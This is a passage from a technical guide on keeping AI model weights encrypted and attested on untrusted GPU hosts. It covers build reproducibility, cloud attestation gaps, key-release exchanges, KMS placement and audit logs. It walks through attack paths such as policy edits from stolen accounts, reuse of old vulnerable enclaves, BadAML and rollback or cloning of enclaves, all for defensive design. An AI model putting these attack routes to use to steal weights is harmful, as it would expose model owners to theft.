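Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source code. The model owner and service provider can share ownership of the code, or they can publish it so that users can check how it handles their prompts. Outside specialists can also help with audits. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers in enclaves, including its launcher's source code. The review covered version 0.3.2, so a developer using a later version would need to know what had changed.

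A program can be malicious even if its source code passed a sound audit. An attacker who breaks into the build system can insert code while the system compiles the approved source. If the developer then enters the resulting program's hash as the reference value, every server running the attacker's code will pass attestation. Even without a break-in, if either the developer or the provider controls the build, the other has no proof that the program was compiled from the agreed source.

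Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to establish that a program matches its source:

- **Reproducible builds.** One party builds the program and publishes it. The others build it again from the same source and check that they get an identical file. Compiling the code, assembling the container and packaging the enclave must all give the same result every time.
- **Binary analysis.** If the build is not reproducible, analysts can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with its source.
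- **A program from a third party.** An outside company or open-source project builds the enclave and publishes evidence that it matches the source. The evidence has to come from one of the other two methods or something similar, and users should check it.

Reproducible builds give the clearest result, because the files either match or differ, whereas an analyst may miss a small but harmful change. But they take care to set up. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave and got the same measurement as the signed version. Intel had fixed the versions of the build tools to make this possible, but one script reused an old build environment if it found one, which could have changed the result.

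In April 2025, CENSUS found no equivalent way to rebuild Intel's TDX module from source. A verifier could compare MRSEAM, the hash of the loaded module, with a value from Intel, but outsiders could not confirm which source code had produced the module.

Reproducible builds can also fail to reveal a compromised compiler, because everyone who uses it can produce the same malicious program. Developers therefore need to check their build tools and where they come from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers were using an unencrypted connection to download tools for building SGX enclaves. Someone on the network could have replaced the tools with altered copies.

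To keep the enclave small, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the loader needs, instead of using a general-purpose image with many unused programs. Each added library brings its own bugs and suppliers, whom an attacker could target.

### What outsiders can check in each cloud

A developer can audit and rebuild its own loader, but a cloud provider often supplies the firmware or other software beneath it. Providers differ in how much of that software customers can inspect.

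Microsoft's Azure puts a "paravisor" inside each confidential virtual machine, below the customer's operating system and with more privileges. In the talk *OpenHCL*, Microsoft engineer Oo explains that the paravisor lets older operating systems run and provides services such as a virtual TPM. A TPM (trusted platform module) records boot measurements and signs them, and a virtual TPM does this in software. On AMD machines, according to Microsoft slides (2024), the processor measures the paravisor layer and the virtual TPM measures the customer's system. The evidence about the developer's loader therefore depends on Microsoft's code.

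Microsoft has published the paravisor's source. However, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that customers cannot rebuild it and match the result to a running machine. The virtual TPM has a certificate from Microsoft, which shows that the virtual machine is in Azure. Microsoft documents a process in which its own attestation service can check the evidence before its own key vault releases a secret. This is convenient, but a developer who distrusts Microsoft should at least run the verifier and the KMS elsewhere.

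Google uses Intel's standard TDX quotes. It publishes its firmware as a compiled program, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows how to compare the MRTD value in a quote with a value that Google has signed. A match confirms that the machine runs Google's firmware, but it does not show what the firmware does. Google has not published the source and, according to the Ritual essay, builds the firmware with internal tools, so outsiders would have to reverse-engineer it to find out.

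Google's AMD machines require more trust in Google. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the AMD processor's signature covers the hardware and firmware, while a virtual TPM managed by Google covers the bootloader and kernel. VPSBG, a hosting company, avoids this division by including the customer's kernel image in AMD's launch measurement, and it explains how to rebuild its firmware. Customers still have to calculate the reference value for their exact configuration, since the number of virtual processors also affects the measurement.

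AWS Nitro Enclaves provide the simplest evidence. Each enclave receives one signed document that covers its measurements, and the signature chains to AWS's root certificate. Only AWS can issue this document, so it also shows that AWS operates the machine. But AWS also designs the isolation and signs the evidence, so there is no independent hardware signature to check against AWS's own.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a standard TDX or SEV-SNP attestation also contains nothing about where the machine is. According to the Ritual essay, anyone with a suitable server could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a quote that looked as if it came from Google. The location matters because people with physical access to the machine can attack its hardware.

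Google closed much of this gap for TDX in 2026. Each TDX quote includes a certificate with an identifier for the processor's platform, and customers can now look up that identifier in a public registry of Google's machines. Google also adds a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine to the quote, so a quote from another virtual machine fails a check of that hash. Flashbots, which runs blockchain services in enclaves, has added the registry check to its verification software. The registry is still Google's own statement about its machines and does not make the firmware easier to audit.

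If the host in the example is not a large cloud company, the developer could inspect the server, record its platform identifier and accept quotes only from that machine. Intel has also proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, which would let any data-centre operator sign for its processors, though the Ritual essay says the tools were not yet available.

Google made two other changes in 2026. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced the general release of Intel Trust Authority as a verifier for Confidential Space, so Google no longer has to check the evidence about its own service. Google also worked with Apple on open-source host software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a permanent list of the Google hardware it uses and requires attestation from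 at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data if compromised. Google Cloud describes the host software as built specifically for Apple's service, so other customers may not receive the same transparency.

Azure and Nitro seem to have changed less. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, still describe Azure's evidence as coming from the virtual TPM. The Ritual essay, written before Google opened its registry, reported no sign that Microsoft or AWS planned to change their approach. The developer in the example needs GPUs and wants to limit trust in the host, so its best choice among these options is TDX with a standard quote and firmware it can rebuild.

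### Debug mode and unmeasured inputs

Attestation can mislead without any forgery. Debug mode, which engineers use to find faults in an enclave, also lets the host read the enclave's memory. On TDX the debug setting is separate from the software measurements, so a loader has the same hashes with debugging on or off. A verifier that compares only the hashes would approve a machine whose operator could read the weights. The verifier must also require debugging to be off on the CPU and every GPU.

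Test tools can cause a similar problem. Trustee's command-line client includes a sample attester that produces fake evidence, so that engineers can try the system without special hardware. Trustee's default policy blocks the release of secrets based on this evidence. If an engineer relaxes the policy for a test and later copies it to a live system, that system could release a real key to an ordinary machine.

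Other gaps come from inputs that nobody measures. A host gives each virtual machine ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can include small programs that the kernel runs. The Ritual essay describes BadAML, an attack published in 2025 in which a malicious host uses these programs to read and change an enclave's private memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced it on SEV-SNP. If the measurements omit the tables, an attacked machine produces the same hashes as a clean one.

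TDX firmware can record the tables in RTMR0, but a verifier also needs a reference value to compare it with. The Ritual essay reports that Google publishes no signed values for the tables. CENSUS matched RTMR1 exactly in its test but did not calculate RTMR0 in advance, because its value varied more between starts. A developer who ignored RTMR0 for the same reason would not detect changes to the tables.

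The loader can go unmeasured. CENSUS started its virtual machine from a single image that contained the kernel, its first files and its settings, and found that some of the later registers stayed at zero, which means that no software had added a measurement there. If the loader sits on an ordinary disk and starts after the kernel, and no measured software checks it, the host operator can replace it without changing the quote. Packing the loader into the measured image prevents this. Before uploading any weights, the developer can test the setup by altering the loader, the driver and the settings one at a time and confirming that the verifier rejects each altered machine.

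## How the decryption key is released

Once the example server's attestation passes, the KMS has to send the 32-byte data key to the loader. Every message between them goes through the host, whose operator can record, delay or block it.

### The exchange between the loader and the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine the request for the key with the proof of identity, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows much the same order. The exchange in the example has seven steps and runs over TLS, the protocol that also protects websites.

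| Step | What happens | What the host operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loader creates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt them. | Nothing, because the loader does this in private memory |
| 2 | The loader opens a TLS connection to the KMS, which sends a nonce. | The address of the KMS and the time |
| 3 | The loader gets a quote that covers the nonce and the public key. | Possibly the whole quote, since the quoting enclave runs outside the virtual machine. It contains no secrets. |
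| 4 | The loader sends the quote, the public key and the wrapped data key. | Ciphertext. The operator may already have the wrapped data key, which was in cloud storage. |
| 5 | The KMS checks the evidence against the policy and unwraps the data key. | Nothing, because this happens elsewhere |
| 6 | The KMS encrypts the data key with the loader's public key and returns it. | Ciphertext of a predictable length |
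| 7 | The loader recovers the data key and starts decrypting the weights. | Traffic to the GPUs, which suggests that the KMS agreed |

In step 6, two layers of encryption protect the data key, an outer one from TLS and an inner one made with the loader's public key. If someone broke into the TLS connection, the inner layer would still hide the data key.

Anyone who has the public key can encrypt something with it, so the inner layer does not prove that the reply came from the KMS. If the loader failed to check the KMS's certificate, the host operator could pose as the KMS, return its own data key and supply a file encrypted with that key. The server would then run the operator's model instead of the developer's. The file could also exploit a bug in the loader, which would let the operator request the real data key from inside a machine that still passed attestation. To prevent this, the developer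 can build the certificate it trusts into the loader, so that the measurement covers the certificate.

An operator who saved the key exchange and the encrypted file might recover the data key years later with a quantum computer. Researchers expect 256-bit AES to withstand quantum computers, but common public-key methods such as RSA would not. Newer versions of TLS can use key exchanges designed to resist quantum computers. These are worth using, but a model may lose much of its value before such an attack becomes possible, and the other weaknesses in key release are more urgent.

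### Encrypting a file of two terabytes

The developer can encrypt the weights with AES-GCM, the method that also protects the link to the GPU. It combines a 12-byte nonce with a 4-byte counter, encrypts the result, and XORs the output with 16 bytes of the file. The counter then goes up by one for the next 16 bytes:

ciphertext block = plaintext block ⊕ E(nonce || counter)

A 4-byte counter has 2³² possible values. GCM uses one value for the checksum and leaves another unused, which limits the length of a message:

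(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

This limit is 32 bytes less than 64 GiB. NIST, the US standards institute, sets the same limit in Special Publication 800-38D. The example's 2 TB is 29.1 times the limit, so the developer has to encrypt it in at least 30 pieces.

Much smaller pieces are more practical because the loader can verify a checksum only after reading the whole piece, and it should not use any of the data before then. With pieces of nearly 64 GiB, it would have to hold that much unverified data at a time. Splitting the file into 64 MiB pieces produces 29,803 pieces, whose nonces and checksums add less than 1 MB in total.

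The developer must never use the same nonce twice with the same key. Suppose that AES produces the bits 0110 for some nonce and counter, and that the developer uses them to encrypt both 1010 and 1011:

1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

1100 ⊕ 1101 = 0001

The last line shows where the two originals differ, and anyone can compute it without the key. If the developer encrypted a model and its fine-tuned successor this way, a thief could see which weights had changed. A thief who also had one version unencrypted could work out the other. Repeated nonces also let an attacker forge checksums.

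Numbering the pieces and using each number as the nonce avoids repeats within a file, but each version of the model then needs a new data key. Random nonces also work. NIST allows up to 2³² messages per key with random nonces, and the chance of a repeat among 29,803 pieces is about 6 in 10²¹.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's limits, especially if a developer encrypts many models with one key. The total volume isn't a problem in the example. Its 2 TB contain 125 billion blocks, so an attacker's chance of telling the ciphertext from random data is about 2 in 10¹⁷, by the standard estimate of (125 billion)² / 2¹²⁹. A developer is much more likely to repeat a nonce by mistake.

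If the file is split into pieces, each checksum shows that nobody has changed that piece, but the host could still swap two pieces or leave some out. GCM lets the developer add an unencrypted label to the data that the checksum covers. The label can give the model's name and version, the piece's number and the total number of pieces. The loader works out what each piece's label should be and uses that label when it checks the piece.

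| What the host does | How the loader detects it |
|---|---|
| Changes part of a piece | The checksum does not match the data |
| Swaps pieces 7 and 8 | The checksum does not match the expected piece number |
| Leaves out the last 100 pieces | The loader has 29,703 pieces, but the labels give a total of 29,803 |
| Inserts a piece from an older version | The version differs, and so should the data key |

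The loader must get the correct name and version from a source the host cannot alter, such as the KMS or a list the developer has signed.

NIST's limits also apply to the session keys on the link to the GPU. In its 2024 release notes for the H100, Nvidia promised confidentiality only up to those limits, after which the operator had to restart the virtual machine. Changing the session key during a run would avoid the restart, but according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, driver 580 does not support this when a virtual machine uses a single B200. Before planning a 30-day run, the developer should check whether its GPUs and driver can change the session key during a run, since a restart would require another key release.

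### How key services express the policy

AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* includes a sample policy for AWS's KMS. In outline, the KMS permits a request if it meets four requirements:

- The caller has an account role named "data-processing".
- The request is to decrypt something or to perform one of four related operations.
- The request includes an attestation document that AWS has signed for a Nitro enclave.
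- The hash of the enclave's image matches the value in the policy.

In the example, the developer would permit only decryption. It could also require an "encryption context", a label that AWS ties to the wrapped data key. If the label names the model, the KMS unwraps the key only for a request that names the same model.

A single permission without an attestation condition can defeat the policy, because AWS combines all the permissions that apply to a key. Prowler, a cloud-security scanner, checks for such permissions with *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*. It rates them as high severity because anyone with permission to decrypt could use the key from outside the enclave.

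Nitro Enclaves cannot use GPUs, so this policy would not work for the example server. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* describes similar conditions for EC2 instances, AWS's ordinary virtual machines. In both cases the developer has to trust AWS's signature on the measurements.

In Microsoft's Secure Key Release, the developer attaches a policy to a key in Azure's key vault. The policy names a verifier and the results that the verifier's token must contain. If the token satisfies the policy, the vault encrypts the key for that enclave and sends it, whereas AWS keeps the wrapping key and returns only the data key. An Azure enclave that receives a wrapping key can unwrap every data key encrypted with it without contacting the vault again, so each model should have its own wrapping key.

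Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design with the same weakness. The model provider encrypts the weights as a container image, the usual package for cloud software, and sends its private key to the enclave after attestation. Red Hat presents the design as work in progress.

Google's Confidential Space puts the rule for releasing the key in Google's identity system. An enclave exchanges its attestation token for a temporary credential and uses that to call Google's KMS. TLS protects the reply, so the connection must end inside the enclave. Trustee's key broker checks its own policy and encrypts the secret for the enclave before sending it.

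None of AWS's attestation conditions covers GPU evidence. Azure and Google base their decisions on tokens, so they can consider GPU results only if the verifier includes them in the token. Trustee can require approved values for both the CPU and the GPU, according to Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. Fortanix, which sells online and on-premises key management, also checks both before releasing a key, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*.

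| Service | Where the developer sets the rule | What the enclave receives | Can the rule cover GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | On the key or the caller's account role | The data key | No |
| Azure Secure Key Release | On the key | The key from the vault | If the token includes GPU results |
| Google Confidential Space | In the identity system | A credential for calling the KMS | If the token includes GPU results |
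| Trustee | In the key broker | The stored secret | Yes |
| Fortanix | In its attestation and key services | The model key | Yes |

The KMS in the example doesn't need to check the GPUs, because the audited loader checks all eight before it requests the key. A KMS that also checks them would protect the weights if the loader's check had a bug. When testing the setup with altered software, the developer should use a key that protects nothing valuable. Nvidia's template adds tests with a GPU outside confidential mode and with expired certificate data, which should also end in a refusal.

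### Three places to keep the KMS

Attestation conditions protect the key only while they remain in its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at AWS. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the wrapping key, edits the key's policy to let the stolen account use it, and decrypts the weights. The enclave's isolation does not prevent this theft because the intruder never uses the enclave.

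AWS also has "grants", which give an account permission to use a key without changing the policy, so an alarm on policy edits would not catch every version of this attack. The developer has to restrict and monitor both policy edits and grants.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, and some of these services already support attestation. But the intruder in their case succeeds against this option, and so could anyone who compromised the provider. If the provider also runs the GPU server, the developer is entrusting the KMS to the company it wanted to keep away from the weights.

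The developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps with another cloud company. A stolen account at the GPU provider then gives no access to the policy. An intruder could still edit the policy by stealing the account of one of the developer's KMS administrators, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this setup eliminates the risk of such an edit. The developer also has to build the KMS securely, protect a connection over the internet, and verify attestations correctly.

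The third option is to run the KMS inside the enclave. If the audited software has no command for exporting the key or changing the rules, an intruder with a stolen account cannot do either, but could still shut the machine down. If the key existed only in the enclave's memory, a shutdown would destroy it and leave 2 TB of ciphertext that nobody could decrypt, so the developer would need another protected copy of the key or the weights.

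| Location of the KMS | With a stolen administrator account at the GPU provider | With a stolen administrator account for the KMS | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU provider's service | The intruder edits the policy and decrypts the weights | The same | Trusting the provider with the key |
| Developer's own machine | The intruder can copy the encrypted file but not unwrap its key | The intruder edits the policy and decrypts the weights | Building and running a secure KMS |
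| Inside the enclave | The intruder can stop the server | No such account, if the software has no administrator commands | Losing the key in a shutdown; no record made outside the host |

For the example, a KMS on the developer's own machine is the best of the three, but the developer must also make sure that one stolen account is not enough to change the KMS's policy.

### Making one stolen account insufficient

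The easiest remedy is to separate duties, so that one group can edit the policy and another can use the key. However, this gives little protection if the first group can give itself permission to use the key. The developer needs a rule preventing this that the KMS administrators cannot change. Large cloud accounts usually allow such rules to be set for the whole organisation. This moves the risk to whoever controls the organisation-level rules, so the developer should rarely use the accounts that can change them and should guard those accounts more closely.

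Azure lets a developer mark a key's release policy as immutable, after which nobody can edit it. An intruder with an administrator account could delete the key but could not relax its release conditions. However, when the developer updates the loader, its new measurement will not match the old policy. The developer then has to create a new wrapping key and wrap the data key again, so some protected system must still be able to recover the data key.

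The developer can also require two or more people to approve every policy change. An intruder would then need to steal several accounts or deceive several people. This requirement slows changes, especially when a flaw appears at night, and it only helps if the approvers understand what they are approving. A request to replace one 96-digit hash with another looks the same whether or not the new loader is malicious. Approvers should see the hash, the source version and the result of an independent build.

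For a valuable model, the developer could divide the data key K between two key services with different administrators. It picks a random 32-byte value K₁ and calculates the other part:

K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

The loader attests to both services, collects both values and combines them to recover K. An intruder who controls one service gets 32 random bytes that reveal nothing about K. However, both services must be working when the server starts. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, both are available 99.8% of the time. Requiring any two of three parts raises availability to 99.9997%, but the developer then has three services to secure.

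Some cloud companies let customers keep the wrapping key in a device outside the cloud. The cloud's KMS forwards each request to that device, so the customer can refuse requests or disconnect the device. This prevents the cloud company from decrypting anything alone, but it may not stop the intruder who edited the policy. If the device does not receive the attestation, it cannot distinguish the intruder's requests from the loader's. To do so, it would have to check the attestation itself, and the developer would then be running most of its own KMS.

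For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This suits the example, which needs one release in 30 days. If the KMS were online for 15 minutes, an intruder could reach it over the network for about 0.03% of the month. An accidental restart would cause a longer outage, because someone has to connect the KMS before the server can load the model again. A person should also confirm the reason for each connection, because keeping the KMS offline adds little protection if the host operator can bring it online just by restarting the server.

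### Changing keys and withdrawing approval

Changing the wrapping key is quick because the 2 TB file stays as it is. But the developer then has to disable the old wrapping key, because many key services keep old versions to decrypt old data.

A leaked data key requires more work because the developer has to encrypt all 2 TB again with a new key. This has to happen in an enclave or another place where the developer can safely handle readable weights. At 10 GB a second, the encryption would take a little over three minutes, not counting the time to move the file. Even then, a thief who has the old file and the old data key can still read the weights.

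Separate keys limit the damage from a leak. NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, a design for protecting software at customers' sites, gives each customer its own decryption key. A developer could do this with little extra storage by wrapping one data key separately for each customer, and could then cut off one customer without affecting the others. But the same data key would decrypt every customer's file, so a leak of that key from one site would expose them all. To prevent this, the developer would need a different data key and a separately encrypted 2 TB file for each site.

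The developer also has to withdraw approval from old software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave", in which someone restarts an old enclave with a known flaw. It could happen in the example as follows:

1. The developer finds a bug that lets a malicious file take control of the loader. It releases a corrected version and adds the new measurement to the policy.
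2. It leaves the old measurement there so that servers can return to the old version if the new one fails.
3. The host operator, who kept a copy of the old loader, starts it on genuine hardware.
4. The old loader passes attestation, and the KMS sends it the data key.
5. The operator exploits the bug and copies the weights.

This attack works because the KMS policy still accepts the old loader. The KMS applies the policy correctly, and the attacker does not need to forge a signature or break the hardware.

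For a routine update, the developer can approve the new measurement, restart the servers with the new software, and then remove the old measurement. If the update fixes a serious flaw, the developer should remove the old measurement immediately, even though any server that restarts before it is updated will lose access to the key. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises operators to "preserve rollback values" after changing the guest image. That makes recovery easier, but the developer should store the old values outside the live policy and have someone review any value before it is reused.

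Policies based on a signature are particularly vulnerable because they accept every old version that the developer has signed. Nitro Enclaves record the certificate that signed the image, and a KMS policy can accept any image signed with that certificate. This saves the developer from editing the policy for every release. A list of exact image hashes takes more work but is much safer.

Emergency repairs can make these rules harder to follow. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to replace a failed virtual machine but not to obtain unencrypted keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the KMS does not release the key until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. For the container version of its design, Nvidia also asks for a record of who disabled key release in an emergency, why they did so, what it affected and how recovery will be approved.

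Revoking a key does not remove it from a running enclave. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model provider disables a model key, after which decryption should fail when the machine boots or the service starts. If the developer in the example revokes the key at the end of day 12, the server still has the decrypted weights and could answer about 3.1 million more requests over the remaining 18 days, as long as the host operator does not restart it.

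The developer could build an expiry into the loader. The loader would request permission from the KMS every few hours and erase the weights and the data key if it received a refusal or no response. Because the developer has audited the loader and attestation covers it, the host operator could not simply remove this check. The loader would need a clock that the host cannot slow down, and a long KMS outage would stop the service. An expiry cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

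### Who holds the keys in practice

Nvidia publishes a reference design for companies that want to run another company's model on their own machines. It has one version for virtual machines and one for containers, and Nvidia last updated the container version on 1 June 2026. Nvidia's *Introduction* states the aim as leaving the model provider in exclusive control of the weights while the customer controls its own data. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties, including these five:

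| Party | What it controls | What it should not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the virtual machine's software and the key-release policy | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer | Who may send requests, where outputs go and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | The machines, their firmware and the launch of the virtual machine | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
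| Provider of the confidential-computing software | Start-up, measurement and attestation tools | Live model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy and the KMS settings | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

In the example, the developer is the model provider and the host operator is the platform operator. The table does not specify who acts as the key-release authority. A developer that distrusts the host should take that role itself or give it to a company with no connection to the host. Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not stop.

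In the version for virtual machines, the model provider uploads its keys and policy to an "on-prem KMS". If that means a server on the customer's premises, the customer may be able to tamper with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model owner who controls the KMS can technically decrypt the weights if only software enforces its policy. A KMS at the customer's site should therefore keep its keys in an HSM that only the model provider can administer.

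In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, the software provider and the platform operator register the approved measurements, called reference values. If the operator could do this without review, it could approve a loader that copied the weights. The model provider should therefore approve every reference value before the verifier uses it.

Nvidia's tested version for virtual machines uses two Fortanix products. One verifies the machine and issues it a certificate, and the other stores or wraps the model key and releases it under the policy. In Fortanix's *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application*, the customer downloads a certificate from its Fortanix account and sends it to the model owner, who loads it into its own KMS to enable key release. The model owner should therefore find out who can change the attestation rules in the customer's account and who can change the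 key policy in its own.

Nvidia validated this setup on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which together have about 760 GiB of memory. That is much less than the 2 TB in the example, so the test is evidence that the division of roles works, but not that a model this large can start up.

The AI company Cohere uses enclaves mainly to protect customers' data. In Cohere's *Security Model* for its Model Vault Encrypted service, the enclave creates the keys for incoming requests and never shares the private ones with Cohere. The customer's software checks the enclave's attestation through Intel Trust Authority and then encrypts each prompt for that enclave. Neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the prompt in transit, but they may see its size and timing and which model the customer is using.

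Cohere's customers decide whether an enclave may have their prompts, whereas in the example the developer's KMS decides whether an enclave may have the key to the weights. Cohere's security model does not describe a KMS that releases a key for the weights, so customers cannot infer from it who could decrypt the model. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* states that the processor's memory-encryption keys are gone once the enclave shuts down. A service that protects both prompts and weights needs three kinds of key: a pair that the enclave creates for requests, memory keys that stay in the processor, and a data key that the model owner releases.

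## How the log is protected from alteration and omission

The 30-day run in the example produces two logs. The KMS, which runs on the developer's own machine, holds the single release record. The loader sends about 5.2 million use records out through the host.

### Who could tamper with each log

The host operator cannot reach the KMS, so it cannot change a release record. It can block the loader's request, but then the server gets no key. The people who could falsify this log work for the developer. A KMS administrator could delete an entry, add a false one, or change the software so that it releases a key without recording the release.

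The host operator is the main threat to use records. If the loader signs each record with a key that the attestation covers, nobody outside the enclave can forge one. But the operator can block records in transit, hold them back, or delete them from the server's disk. In Nvidia's reference design, the model provider decides which events its software emits, and the platform operator decides whether anyone collects them. A developer that wants to use the records as evidence should collect them itself.

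| Action | Release records | Use records |
|---|---|---|
| Forge | A KMS administrator | Someone who gets a malicious loader approved or takes over the real one |
| Delete | An administrator of the KMS or its log | The host operator, until the records leave the server; then an administrator of the developer's log |
| Delay | The host operator, but the key arrives late too | The host operator |
| Suppress | A KMS administrator | The host operator, by dropping traffic |

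With some key services, the host can also add misleading release records. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) explains that AWS's KMS accepts an attestation document for up to five minutes and does not tie it to one request. A host that sees the document and has the account's credentials can reuse the document in more requests. AWS encrypts the replies for the enclave, so the host learns no keys. But the extra requests would presumably appear in the log under the enclave's identity, so an auditor would overcount releases. The KMS in the example prevents this by requiring a new nonce for every request.

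### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The log keeper hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

As with TDX's measurement registers, a change carries forward: if someone edits entry 2 of five, the hashes from h(2) to h(5) all change.

An administrator who controls the whole log can edit an entry and then recalculate every later hash, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, an administrator can rewrite only the current day's entries without being caught. The auditor can also use the copy to check whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log.

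Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. To confirm the first request of the month against the final hash, an auditor would need all 5.2 million entries, including those about other customers.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree avoids this problem by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with entries a, b, c and d, the keeper calculates:

ab = H(H(a) || H(b))

cd = H(H(c) || H(d))

root = H(ab || cd)

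To prove that c is in the log, the keeper gives the auditor c, H(d) and ab. The auditor hashes c, combines the result with H(d) to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already has, c is in the log. The two hashes the keeper supplied, H(d) and ab, are called an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The example's 5,184,000 entries fall between 2²² (about 4.2 million) and 2²³ (about 8.4 million), so a proof needs at most 23 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof's hashes take up at most 736 bytes.

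The auditor sees only one entry, but could guess the contents of a neighbouring entry if they are short and predictable, then check the guess against that entry's hash. Adding a random value to each entry prevents this.

A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changes to its old entries. Suppose the keeper adds e and f:

ef = H(H(e) || H(f))

new root = H(old root || ef)

An auditor who kept the old root needs only the hash ef to check the new one. Other log sizes require more hashes, but at most 24 for the example's log.

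A dishonest keeper could still maintain two trees and show one to a customer and the other to an auditor. Each tree would pass every check, and the customer and auditor would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. The developer can make this comparison routine by appointing a witness, an independent organisation that checks each new root for consistency and signs it. Auditors then accept only roots the witness has signed.

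Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the entries added to them. They cannot detect a key release that the KMS never logged, or a use record that the host dropped before it reached the log.

### AWS CloudTrail

A developer who uses AWS's KMS can get a signed hash chain from CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in an account. For a KMS call from a Nitro enclave, AWS records the enclave's ID and the hash of its image. According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, these fields can appear for five operations, including decryption, but only if the request contained a signed attestation document. A successful decryption logged without them therefore means someone got the data key without proving what software would receive it.

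CloudTrail produces a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the names and SHA-256 hashes of the log files from the past hour. It also contains the hash and signature of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain. AWS signs each digest with a private key specific to the AWS region.

CloudTrail issues a digest every hour, even when nothing happened in the account, so an auditor can tell an hour with no activity from one whose digest is missing. A missing digest isn't always suspicious, since delivery problems can make digests arrive late or out of order.

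AWS provides a command that detects changed or deleted log files and digests. It checks only the log files that a digest lists, so auditors should not treat any other file in the folder as evidence. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* states that log files don't list events in order, so auditors also need to sort the events by timestamp.

The log arrives too late to stop a theft. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery delay of about five minutes but does not guarantee it. If CloudTrail cannot reach the customer's storage, it retries delivery for 30 days. A server like the one in the example would need about 25 seconds after the key release to load its weights, so it could answer about 550 requests before a record with the average delay arrived.

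An account administrator, or an intruder with that person's password, can still do the following:

- **Switch off validation.** CloudTrail keeps logging but produces no digests. If the administrator does this from 2 to 10 January, no digest will ever cover the log files from those eight days.
- **Stop logging or delete the trail.** AWS sends a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the command to stop. If logging restarts, the first new digest has blanks where the previous digest's hash and signature would be.
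- **Break delivery.** A wrong setting on the storage folder keeps log files and digests from arriving.
- **Delete the files.** Logs and digests both sit in the customer's own storage. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests requiring a second login factor for deletions.

An intruder who stops the log will usually leave a visible gap, but the developer may not be able to find out what happened during it. The developer should send the log files to a separate account with different administrators. The digests do not protect against AWS itself, which holds the signing keys.

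### Why enclaves are bad at remembering

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, and the disk it writes to belongs to the host. The enclave can encrypt and sign its files, but an old copy of a file still has a valid signature. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on groups of enclaves that take votes, gives the example of an attacker restoring an enclave to its state before a vote, which lets the enclave vote again.

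Suppose the loader kept its use records only on the host's disk. On day 12 the operator crashes the server, restores the disk's contents from the day before, and restarts it. The records of 172,800 requests are gone, but the remaining hash chain is intact. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) calls this an offline rollback attack. While the enclave is running, it can compare the disk with hashes in its own memory, but the crash erases those hashes, so the restarted software cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

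The operator could also run two copies of an enclave and send some customers to one whose records never reach the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even when a cloud provider's staff cannot log in to customers' machines, the provider can usually still duplicate those machines or shut them down through an administration interface. *The Forking Way* (2024) groups rollback and cloning as "forking" attacks because both create two histories from one starting point.

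*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) analysed 72 designs and found that cloning worked against 14. Seven of the 14 saved nothing to disk, so a rollback attack had nothing to restore. Three others already had a defence against rollback. SGX makes cloning easy because copies of an enclave on the same machine share the key that protects their saved data, and a secret given to one copy is available to all.

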